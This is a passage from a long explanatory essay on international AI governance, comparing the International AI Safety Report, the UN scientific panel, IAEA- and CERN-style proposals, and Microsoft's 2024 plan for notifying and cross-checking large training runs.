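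More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. An advisory panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept, so governments could influence the report but not veto it. In 2024, Ireland's representative recorded a brief dissent, calling the tone of the interim report "excessively negative".

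The report comes close to answering the questions in the Financial Times article. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, how it might develop by 2030, what risks it poses and how to manage them. It makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out subjects such as bias and copyright, partly because the UN panel was going to cover broader concerns.

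The International AI Safety Report draws on existing research. Its writers could not use classified or proprietary data for the interim version, as Pouget and colleagues pointed out, but public information still supported some important findings. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks that year, which somewhat supports Suleyman and Schmidt's hope for voluntary openness. But these frameworks describe what companies plan to do, and according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, nobody knew how well they worked in practice.

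That update, in November 2025, was the second in two months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio and the two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained that a single yearly report could not keep up with advances in AI. Shorter updates are a sensible solution, although they leave less time for review.

The report does not have full international support. China nominated a member of the 2026 advisory panel, but the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, did not. Many American researchers took part as individuals. The British government holds the copyright, and its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat.

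### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN secretary-general set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report the following year called for an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiation over the terms. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called that negotiation arduous. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

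One of the main disputes was over how independent the panel should be from governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its members, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. The resulting panel looks more like IPAIS than the IPCC. The General Assembly appoints its 40 experts for three years, but they serve in a personal capacity and governments do not approve their reports. The panel is not allowed to deal with military AI.

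Pouget and colleagues had advised against this arrangement. They feared that a scientist-led UN panel would cover AI's risks in too little depth and still lack the political support that comes from writing a report with governments. Oweke thought the panel's independence could give its findings credibility, unless governments came to see the panel as irrelevant to their needs.

The United Nations chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, became co-chairs. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. Its report covered much more than safety, including health, education, jobs, human rights and the thousands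 of languages that AI systems serve badly. The panel also listed questions on which it could not yet draw firm conclusions, such as how AI would affect employment.

Three months is very little time for such a broad assessment, and the panel relied on earlier work. It cites the International AI Safety Report several times, including for the claim that companies know much more about the safety of their models than outsiders do. Besides Bengio, at least two panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, had been senior advisers to that report. The overlap helps keep the two consistent, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

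On 6 and 7 July the panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had explained in January that the meeting was for exchanging views and had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The panel will write its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

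### Conflicts of interest

Suleyman and Schmidt were too optimistic in expecting that a panel would avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of research and policy. Even if the panel recommends nothing, its decision about whether the evidence shows that a model is dangerous can affect a company's value. Suleyman and Amodei were running companies whose products IPAIS would have assessed.

Excluding everyone from industry would remove many of the people who understand the newest models best. The International AI Safety Report deals with this by letting companies comment. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition, but the writers did not have to accept their suggestions.

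The UN panel has company employees as full members. Oweke counted four members, out of 40, whose main job was at a large American technology firm. He also pointed out that the resolution creating the panel did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure, whereas the IPCC's member governments set its rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

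Definitions can introduce bias, just as money can. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the UN report for defining AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. He argued that this apparently neutral wording was political because it makes it easier to overlook who is responsible for harm. The report says elsewhere that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm to the information people rely on, so the definition does not determine its findings. But lawmakers could still adopt the definition without reading the rest of the report.

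### The two bodies against the seven principles

| IPAIS principle | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Global engagement | Partly: nominees from over 30 countries and organisations, but none listed from the US government | Mostly: members from every UN region, with two each from China and the United States |
| Science-led | Yes: the writers control the text | Yes: the members control the text |
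| Focused on safety and security | Yes, especially since 2026 | No: also covers economic, social and cultural effects |
| Impartial, with detailed information from companies | Partly: companies review drafts, but the evidence is existing research | Partly: synthesises existing research and depends on what companies disclose |
| Minimal entanglement with politics | Mostly: no recommendations, but a government institute helps to run it | Mostly: no recommendations, but governments appoint the members |
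| New benchmarks | No: reports other people's tests | No: reports other people's tests |
| Independent funding | Partly: relies on British government support | Partly: relies on donors |

The UN panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Donors can stop giving or expect something in return, so neither body has the stable funding that Suleyman and colleagues wanted.

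The similarities do not show that IPAIS led to either body. The idea was older: in 2018 France and Canada had announced an international panel on AI, partly modelled on the IPCC, that became the Global Partnership on AI. The idea was also popular that autumn, when IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted a body like the IPCC. IPAIS had at least one personal link to the UN's scientific panel, because Bremmer sat on the advisory body that recommended it, as did Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Neither membership proves that the UN took the idea from IPAIS or Microsoft.

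### From evidence to action

At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). The history of the IPCC suggests that knowing about a problem is not enough to solve it. Its first report, in 1990, helped governments agree on a climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Pouget and colleagues claimed that shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation but has been a necessary step towards it in areas such as climate and radiation.

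Timing is a further difficulty with AI. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted lawmakers to understand the technology before regulating it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel adopted the same idea. A scientific panel can shorten the wait for evidence, but it cannot provide conclusive evidence about a danger that has not yet appeared.

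Governments could partly avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance what they would do if a panel reported a particular capability. For example, they could agree that developers must suspend the release of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons until independent experts have checked its safeguards. Some companies have already made similar "if-then" commitments about their own models. A government could make such a commitment binding, but it would then need a regulator with the kind of power IPAIS was designed not to have.

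## 2023 to 2024: the nuclear agency and the physics laboratory as models

OpenAI had called for an international body with that kind of power five months before the IPAIS proposal. Three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on 22 May, three days before Microsoft published its blueprint. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than artificial general intelligence. The agency would cover every project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and electricity use would help with enforcement.

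OpenAI suggested that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into law. Models below the threshold, including open-source ones, would need no licences or audits. The founders thought the systems of 2023 posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies.

They also suggested that major governments could set up a joint project for existing AI efforts to join. They did not mention CERN, but others later used its name for similar proposals.

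### Who wanted an IAEA or a CERN for AI

Gary Marcus had already proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, at first for medical AI, and CLAIRE, a European research network, has promoted the idea since 2018, according to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*. In October 2023, Marcus argued in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* that some problems were too complex for a single laboratory and not profitable enough to interest the big companies. By then he wanted the laboratory to work on safety.

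Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel had also proposed a neutral, non-profit international agency in April 2023. Just before the Senate hearing in May, Altman told Marcus that he liked the idea. Marcus urged him to say so to the senators, and Altman did.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said on 12 June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Five weeks later the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In his speech there, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models. He also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, AI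 tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field.

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak apparently wanted both an agency like the IAEA and a research body like CERN, though accounts of his position differ. The New Arab reported that he supported the former, while the Yale journal article *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* credits him with proposing the latter. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* described a three-part plan for his visit to Washington in June 2023: a summit, a watchdog similar to the IAEA and a research body under CERN's auspices.

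### The Redmond workshop

Microsoft took up the comparisons in October 2023, when it invited experts on several international institutions to a one-day workshop at its headquarters in Redmond. It then asked each of them to write a chapter for *Global Governance*, the 2024 book that also contains the chapter on ICAO. Trevor Findlay of the University of Melbourne, a former member of a UN advisory board on disarmament, wrote about the IAEA, and Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former director-general of CERN, wrote about the laboratory.

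Brad Smith had the two institutions studied, but he did not propose copying either of them in the May 2023 blueprint, his Brussels speech, his Senate testimony or the foreword to the book, which he signed with Natasha Crampton. They wrote in the foreword that finding the best analogy mattered less than working out which of an institution's functions AI needed. Their examples were ICAO, the IPCC and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.

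In May 2023, Smith called for an international research resource for academics. This was the closest he had come to proposing a CERN for AI, but he did not compare it to CERN. An article that credits Smith with proposing an "IAEA for AI" has probably confused him with Altman.

### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA calls its system for detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons "safeguards". For a country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it works as follows:

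1. The country declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where.
2. Inspectors visit the sites, check the accounts, and count or weigh the material. Microsoft's book puts their number at roughly 200.
3. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Laboratories analyse samples, and analysts in Vienna study satellite images and published information. In extreme cases they also use intelligence from member states.
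4. The agency concludes whether the declared material is still in peaceful use. If it has wide enough access, it can also conclude that the country has no undeclared material.
5. If the agency's 35-member board finds that the country has broken its obligations, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

The arithmetic in the second step resembles a shop's stocktaking:

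unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 250 kg and has 447 kg left, 3 kg is missing. To judge whether such a gap matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The main values are:

- 8 kg of plutonium
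- 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235)
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations.

A country would need to divert 1,875 kg of fuel containing 4% uranium-235 to obtain 75 kg of that isotope, and would still have to enrich the uranium. The agency therefore aims to detect such a diversion within about a year, but aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month.

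The 3 kg in the example is less than half a significant quantity and may just be a measurement error. Errors are a bigger problem in large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not detect a small theft there from the accounts alone, so the agency also relies on seals and cameras.

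The last step depends on politics. No country has a veto on the IAEA's board, which decides such cases by simple majority and has reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran to the Security Council. But any of the Council's five permanent members can block action. Even when they agree, a determined government may continue its weapons program. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

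### Help in return for inspection

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at the UN on 8 December 1953. He wanted the advanced nuclear countries to give the agency some of their nuclear material, which it would supply for medicine, farming, science and electricity. This would leave less material for bombs and give other countries a reason not to build any. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the plan in secret, a small group of countries drafted a statute in Washington, and the IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957.

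The nuclear agency never became a large supplier of nuclear material, because the two superpowers preferred to supply their friends directly and other countries started their own programmes. But the underlying bargain survived, in which countries accept inspections and the agency helps them use nuclear technology. Findlay thinks such a bargain between rich and poor countries can decide whether an international regime succeeds.

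Giving countries technology can also spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI agency could avoid some of this risk by offering access to models over the internet, which it could withdraw, instead of copies of the weights. But some governments would not want their hospitals or ministries to depend on a service that a foreign organisation could switch off.

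The IAEA's inspection powers grew slowly. At first countries accepted safeguards voluntarily, usually because a supplier wanted assurance that nobody would misuse its material. The NPT, which entered into force in 1970, made safeguards compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. It exempted the five countries it recognised as nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

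Iraq exposed the system's main weakness by working on a bomb in secret after it had joined the NPT and while it let inspectors check its declared material. Some of this work took place in other buildings at a site they visited. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol and approved it in 1997, more than 43 years after Eisenhower's speech. The protocol requires countries to report on much more of their nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. Adoption is voluntary. Most countries have adopted the protocol, but in 2024 Findlay still listed Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that had not.

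The IAEA has much weaker powers over the safety of nuclear power stations. It recommends standards and sends experts to countries that invite them, but governments remain responsible for safety. Even after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, it did not gain the power to require safety inspections. Findlay reports that the recommendations have improved countries' behaviour over time, though countries tend to agree only on what the least willing among them will accept.

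The agency OpenAI proposed would have been considerably stronger than the IAEA, because it would have tested the safety of civilian systems and restricted their use. The IAEA leaves decisions about reactor safety to national regulators, and its compulsory inspections check only whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. An AI regulator would have to ask whether ordinary civilian use of a model is itself dangerous, which is harder to answer by counting things.

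### What would inspectors count?

Safeguards work because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. An AI agency would need an equivalent, and the main candidates are specialised chips, large training runs and model weights.

| | Scarcity | Ease of detection | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Few countries can produce them | Fairly easy at known sites: they are radioactive, and production leaves traces | Impossible |
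| Advanced AI chips | Few factories make them, but buyers are numerous | Easy to count at known sites; small stocks are easy to hide | Requires an extremely advanced factory |
| Large training runs | Need thousands of chips for weeks or months | Visible in billing and power records, if someone looks | Others can repeat them, at falling cost |
| Model weights | Scarce only while the developer keeps them secret | Very hard to detect | Perfect and almost free |

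A model's weights resemble a finished weapon more than raw material, since they contain the capability itself. But they are very poorly suited to safeguards. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who finds the file in one data centre can't tell from it whether there is another copy elsewhere. Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, whereas weights can be stolen by copying the file and leaving the original in place.

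Training runs are easier to notice while they are under way. Compute providers can see large jobs in their records, and 10,000 chips that draw 700 watts each need 7 megawatts before cooling. But inspectors cannot seal a training run and count it again the next year, as they could with a stock of material. If they arrive after it has finished, they need reliable records of what the chips did.

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material because they are physical goods made by a few manufacturers. Counting them would be easier than weighing plutonium in a large plant, since each chip can have a serial number.

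The agency would also need something like the IAEA's "significant quantity". Suppose it chose 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, and each chip sustained a hundred trillion operations per second. To reach that threshold, a country would need about 129,000 chips for ninety days, or about 32,000 for a year. If it owned a million chips, it could hide just over 3% of them and complete one forbidden training run a year, so inspectors would need a very complete count.

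A quantity of this kind would soon become outdated, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly. The agency's members could dispute each revision of the threshold.

Counting chips also reveals little about how they are used. The same machines can forecast the weather one week and train a dangerous model the next, and they look much the same on camera. Inspectors would need access to records inside the data centre, or the privacy-preserving techniques that Heim and colleagues hoped for. Companies and governments would probably resist giving foreign inspectors more than that.

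Copying the IAEA is thus most promising before a large model exists, when there are chips and training runs to monitor. CIRSD, an international policy institute, noted that several nuclear experts had advised the AI community not to follow nuclear governance too closely. Monitoring chips could still be worthwhile, as long as governments did not expect the kind of control they have over plutonium.

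### How CERN works

Unlike the nuclear agency, CERN was founded to share the cost of research. After the Second World War, physicists in the United States were building particle accelerators that no European country could afford alone. Twelve European governments agreed in 1951 to create a joint laboratory, for which they chose a site in Geneva. They signed its convention in 1953 and formally established it on 29 September 1954. CERN was also meant to bring former enemies together, and it was the first intergovernmental organisation that Germany joined after the war.

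The laboratory builds and runs the machines, which include the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator. More than 13,000 physicists use them, while the laboratory itself has about 3,390 permanent staff and fellows. Most users work at universities and institutes in their own countries, where they build many parts of the detectors.

When Llewellyn Smith wrote his chapter, CERN had 23 member countries, and each sent two delegates to its Council, usually an official and a scientist. CERN's convention forbids the director-general to take instructions from any government. It also bars CERN from any concern with military requirements and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available. Companies can license CERN's technology, and its best-known invention, the World Wide Web, is outside particle physics.

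CERN's members pay according to their national income over the previous three years, with some adjustments and a maximum share. Without these, a country with 10% of the members' combined income would pay 10% of the budget. CERN compares this with the share of its contracts that go to the country's companies. If they win only 6%, the return is 6/10, or 0.6, and CERN regards the country as poorly balanced. When the lowest bid for a contract comes from a well-balanced country, up to two bidders from poorly balanced countries may match it if their original bids were within 20% of it.

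This system would cause trouble for an AI laboratory, whose largest purchases would be chips or computing services. If one or two American companies sold the only suitable chips, most of the money would go to them. A European member would have no company to match their bids, so it could not improve its balance that way. Llewellyn Smith briefly notes that buying from a single supplier makes the equipment more compatible but raises the question of what other members' industries get in return.

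American membership would cause further difficulties. CERN's finance committee needs the support of members that provide at least 70% of the contributions, so a country that paid more than 30% could block its recommendations. The United States has more than half of the G7's combined income and would exceed that share if contributions were based on income. A G7 laboratory that copied CERN's rules would have to either cap the American share at 30% and find the rest of the money elsewhere or accept an American veto over its finances.

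### Three versions of a CERN for AI

People who call for a CERN for AI often want different things. One version is a public computing centre for researchers who cannot afford what the large companies have. *Petition for keeping up the progress tempo on AI research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2023) asked governments to build a facility with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. LAION, a group that publishes open models and training data, issued the petition in response to the proposed pause in AI development. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen later called for Europe to pool its AI research resources as CERN does. Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* supports the idea as a way to catch up with the United States and China.

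Another version would concentrate on safety research, as Marcus wanted. A paper by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024) for the London think tank Chatham House includes a chapter by Elliot Jones on what an international AI research organisation might do. Chatham House noted that several countries had founded AI safety institutes, some of which had agreed to cooperate, but no single global institution was researching safer AI. *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, combines the two aims and proposes that the laboratory develop AI that people can trust.

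The most ambitious version would train frontier models itself. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage proposed merging the leading AI efforts into one highly secure, transparent project. He had earlier advised on OpenAI's superintelligence text, which suggested something similar. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and favours a project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites, rather than CERN.

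These versions would affect safety differently. A computing centre would let more people study AI but would not bind any company. A safety laboratory might find better safety methods, but companies could ignore them. Only a merged project would reduce the competition that pushes companies to release models early, and the leading companies would have to give up their independence, either voluntarily or because governments forced them to.

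The 2026 essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* argues against the whole idea. It supports a merged project combined with a pause but considers it unrealistic. It expects governments to found one more laboratory that tries to catch up instead. It says that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research, so it recommends a treaty with red lines, followed by an agency like the IAEA. It also reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis called for such an agency at a summit in India in 2026.

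The essay is convincing about laboratories whose main purpose is to compete, but less so about safety research, because an inspector needs to know what to test for, and in 2023 and 2024 nobody had reliable tests for many dangerous capabilities. A joint laboratory could help develop the methods an IAEA for AI would need.

### Open publication and secrecy

CERN can publish almost everything because very little of its work helps anyone build a weapon. Someone who reads about a new particle would also need an accelerator to repeat the experiment, but if an AI laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can use the model.

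Schuhmann and colleagues wanted the public facility to release its models openly so that scientists everywhere could find and correct their faults. For riskier work they proposed safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, but wanted the results to be open too. Security and openness can conflict, because a paper explaining exactly how researchers got a model to design a dangerous virus would help others both defend against the method and repeat it.

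The conflict is more serious for larger machines. If each chip performed a hundred trillion operations per second, 100,000 chips would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, nearly ten times as much as the imaginary developer Norwood used. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested minimum requirements for openly releasing models trained with far less computation. Smaller models for academic research would cause much less concern and could follow CERN's practice with few changes.

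A frontier AI laboratory would need to protect its model weights while publishing its safety methods, such as techniques for testing and controlling models. Approved researchers could examine the most capable models on its premises, but outside scientists could not fully check the results, and members would argue about who should have access. CERN's Council decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus when its agreements with them expired in 2024. A similar break at an AI laboratory would leave the departing researchers with knowledge that the remaining members might consider a security risk.

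The ban on military work would be hard to copy as well. The laboratory could refuse to work for armed forces, but a model that finds software flaws well is useful to an army whatever its developers intended. Some governments might fund the laboratory for that reason.

### The authors' own conclusions

Findlay thought the IAEA had much in common with a possible AI regime, since both would promote a powerful technology while limiting its harm. The IAEA's record gave him some hope, but he considered AI fundamentally different and "potentially even harder to govern". Someone who wants a nuclear weapon has to mine, refine and enrich uranium, build a bomb and find a way to deliver it, all of which are difficult, whereas any citizen of any country might misuse AI.

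He mostly advised governments to avoid the IAEA's mistakes. They should include all the major players from the start but give none of them a veto. The treaty banning nuclear tests has never come into force because specific countries must ratify it first, and some have refused. He also warned against permanently dividing countries into "haves" and "have nots", and recommended that an agency's powers come directly from its founding treaty. The IAEA is about a decade older than the NPT, so India, Pakistan and Israel can sit on its board and judge other countries under a treaty they themselves never joined.

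The advice about "haves" would be hard to put into practice. The countries with the most advanced AI companies would have the most to lose from inspections and the most power to refuse them. The United States and China can also veto Security Council resolutions, so an AI agency would achieve nothing by referring either of them to the Council. Exempting the two countries, as the NPT exempted the nuclear powers, would leave out most of the models the agency was supposed to monitor.

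Llewellyn Smith wrote about what an organisation that governs AI could learn from CERN, but did not say that the world should build a CERN for AI. He assumed that the organisation would not be a laboratory for visiting researchers. Since it would need staff and computing power rather than a machine that takes decades to build, he suggested attaching it to an existing institution so that it could start quickly. He also thought a neutral parent body such as UNESCO could make it easier for rival countries to join. UNESCO had helped to found SESAME, a research centre in Jordan whose members include Iran, Israel and the Palestinians.

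Findlay and Llewellyn Smith differed somewhat on what role companies should have. The IAEA kept the nuclear industry at a distance, and Findlay thought an AI agency must not repeat this flaw, because a few corporations hold much of the expertise in AI. He mentioned the International Labour Organization, in which employers and trade unions have seats alongside governments, as an alternative. Llewellyn Smith was more cautious, expecting full membership for companies to raise new problems, and suggested making them observers or associates.

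Findlay's advice would have suited Microsoft, which had invited him to Redmond and drew attention to the nuclear industry's limited role when it launched the book. His reasoning is still sound, because governments ran almost the whole nuclear industry in the 1950s, whereas companies build nearly all frontier AI models. But an agency can learn what companies know by questioning their engineers and inspecting their data centres, and for that companies need only observer status, not a vote on the rules.

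## 2024: Microsoft's plan for a network instead of one agency

Microsoft wrote the first chapter of *Global Governance* itself and used it to say what it wanted governments to do. The book came out on 17 May 2024, and Microsoft released an updated version that September. In his Brussels speech, Smith had suggested new international agencies modeled on ICAO. Under the 2024 plan, national safety institutes, governments and compute providers would instead work together as a network, without a new agency.

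### Functions before institutions

Microsoft started with the functions that AI governance needs, because most of the institutions it had studied perform several. A government that wants only the IAEA's inspections, for example, has no reason to copy its technical assistance.

Microsoft divided AI governance into three layers. Companies and other experts write industry standards, which set out technical practices in detail. Domestic regulation builds on those standards and makes rules binding within a country. International governance deals with problems that cross borders. For the international layer, Microsoft wanted three outcomes:

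- **Globally significant risk governance:** countries jointly manage the most severe dangers, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons.
- **Regulatory interoperability:** national rules fit together well enough that companies don't have to repeat the same work in every country.
- **Inclusive progress:** people around the world get access to AI models, computing power and training.

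It then took four functions from the case studies.

| Function | Institutions that perform it | Microsoft's proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and managing global risks | IAEA, Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Advance notice of large training runs, shared between governments |
| Setting standards and getting countries to apply them | ICAO, IAEA, FSB, Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Common safety tests; reports on the G7's code of conduct |
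| Building scientific consensus | IPCC | Joint research on measuring capabilities and risks |
| Widening access to resources | CERN, IAEA | Shared computing, skills programmes, technical help |

One function can serve several outcomes. For example, if countries agree on a test for biological risks, they can manage those risks better, and a developer needs to take only one test.

Microsoft also borrowed from the political scientist Robert Keohane, who thought that international institutions help information flow, increase the consequences of breaking rules and make cooperation easier. The plan's early stages mostly supply information, and only the later ones would add consequences for breaking the rules.

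The proposals for inclusive progress are the least specific. Microsoft listed many existing programmes, including its own plans to invest more than $17.5 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure in Australia, Britain, the rest of Europe and Japan. Building data centres widens access to AI, but it is also Microsoft's ordinary business.

### What the financial bodies add

Microsoft considered finance the best example of governance by a network. Christina Parajon Skinner of the University of Pennsylvania wrote the chapter on it.

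The G20 governments set up the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis by strengthening an older forum. The FSB looks for dangers that could spread through the financial system and coordinates the response. International standards for banks existed well before 2008 and did not prevent the crisis. Microsoft concluded that even good AI safety standards would not be enough, and that governments would also have to watch for new risks.

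The G7 started FATF in the 1980s because drug traffickers were laundering money through international banks. It now has nearly 40 members. Its recommendations have no legal force until a country writes them into its own law, but the members check on one another. Assessors examine a country's laws, then visit to see whether the laws work in practice, and FATF publishes the results. A country can lose business after a bad report because foreign banks become warier of dealing with it.

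Regulators set up both bodies by agreeing to work together, without a treaty, so the bodies can change their standards fairly quickly. But Skinner pointed out that no legislature authorised them, even though national laws often end up containing their standards. The public also can't easily find out who sits in the working groups, which makes it easier for special interests to capture them. The same could happen to AI safety institutes if they wrote standards that governments later made compulsory.

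### The proposal step by step

Microsoft described the following scheme for highly capable models:

1. The safety institutes of the participating countries develop common tests and standards, and agree on which models count as highly capable. Experts from companies, universities and civil society help them, much as ICAO's technical panels help its Council.
2. A developer notifies its home government before it trains such a model, and describes the risks and safeguards. The home government is that of the country where the developer has its headquarters.
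3. The compute provider asks the developer for proof of this notice, as part of its know-your-customer checks. It also tells its own home government when it gives a customer a very large amount of compute.
4. The governments compare the two reports and share general information about where companies are developing such models.
5. Later, when the standards and tests are good enough, the developer must also meet them. Its home government, or an outside assessor accredited by the institutes, approves the model. Other countries recognise the approval.
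6. Compute providers need a licence from their home governments. To get one, they must protect their data centres and check their customers, who have to show that they have approval.

The first four steps could begin without new institutions. In April 2024, Britain and the United States had agreed that their safety institutes would work together on research, standards and testing. Microsoft thought other countries could build on that agreement. It cited the "123 agreements" that the United States signs before sending a country significant amounts of nuclear material. These agreements also provide for scientific exchanges and discussions about safeguards.

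Developers from countries outside the network could choose whether to notify a participating government. But if providers inside the network had to ask every customer for proof of notice, outside developers would need it to rent computing power from them. The largest compute providers are American, so the scheme could reach well beyond its members if the United States took part.

Microsoft wanted only the home government to supervise a developer directly, since many countries would worry that other inspectors might leak sensitive information. Trager and colleagues had made the same argument for their International AI Organization, but their organisation would have certified the national regulators. Microsoft proposed no way to check that a home government was doing its job. The omission is surprising because the same book describes FATF's reviews of its members, which provide this kind of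 check.

### A training run between two thresholds

The scheme needs a threshold, and by 2024 the two largest Western regulators had chosen different ones. President Biden's executive order set it at 10²⁶ FLOP and the EU's AI Act at 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft wanted the safety institutes to coordinate on thresholds, which it expected capability tests to eventually supplement or replace.

A developer can estimate its compute before training with a rule of thumb:

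training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

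Suppose that Norwood, the imaginary developer, plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The calculation is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American threshold after about 42 trillion.

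The American and EU duties to notify never overlapped, because President Trump revoked the order seven months before the EU's rules for such models took effect. If they had overlapped, and Norwood were an American company selling in Europe, it would have had to notify the European Commission but not the US government.

Different thresholds would also make comparing reports unreliable. Suppose Norwood rents its machines from Calder, a French compute provider. Calder reports the training run to the European authorities, who ask Washington for the matching notice. Washington has none, although nobody has broken the law. The governments could not tell this harmless case from a real violation.

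Now suppose all the participating countries adopt 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip performs a hundred trillion operations per second, Norwood's run takes 100 million chip-hours, or about 46,000 chips for ninety days. Norwood must notify Washington, and Calder must report to the European authorities. They could then find any of the following:

| Norwood's notice (FLOP) | Calder's report (FLOP) | What the governments learn |
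|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | The reports agree |
| None | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Norwood probably trained without giving notice, unless Calder mistook another large job for training |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Norwood understated its plans, changed them or trained something else as well |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ | None | Calder failed to report, or Norwood delayed the training or moved it elsewhere |
| None | None | Nothing |

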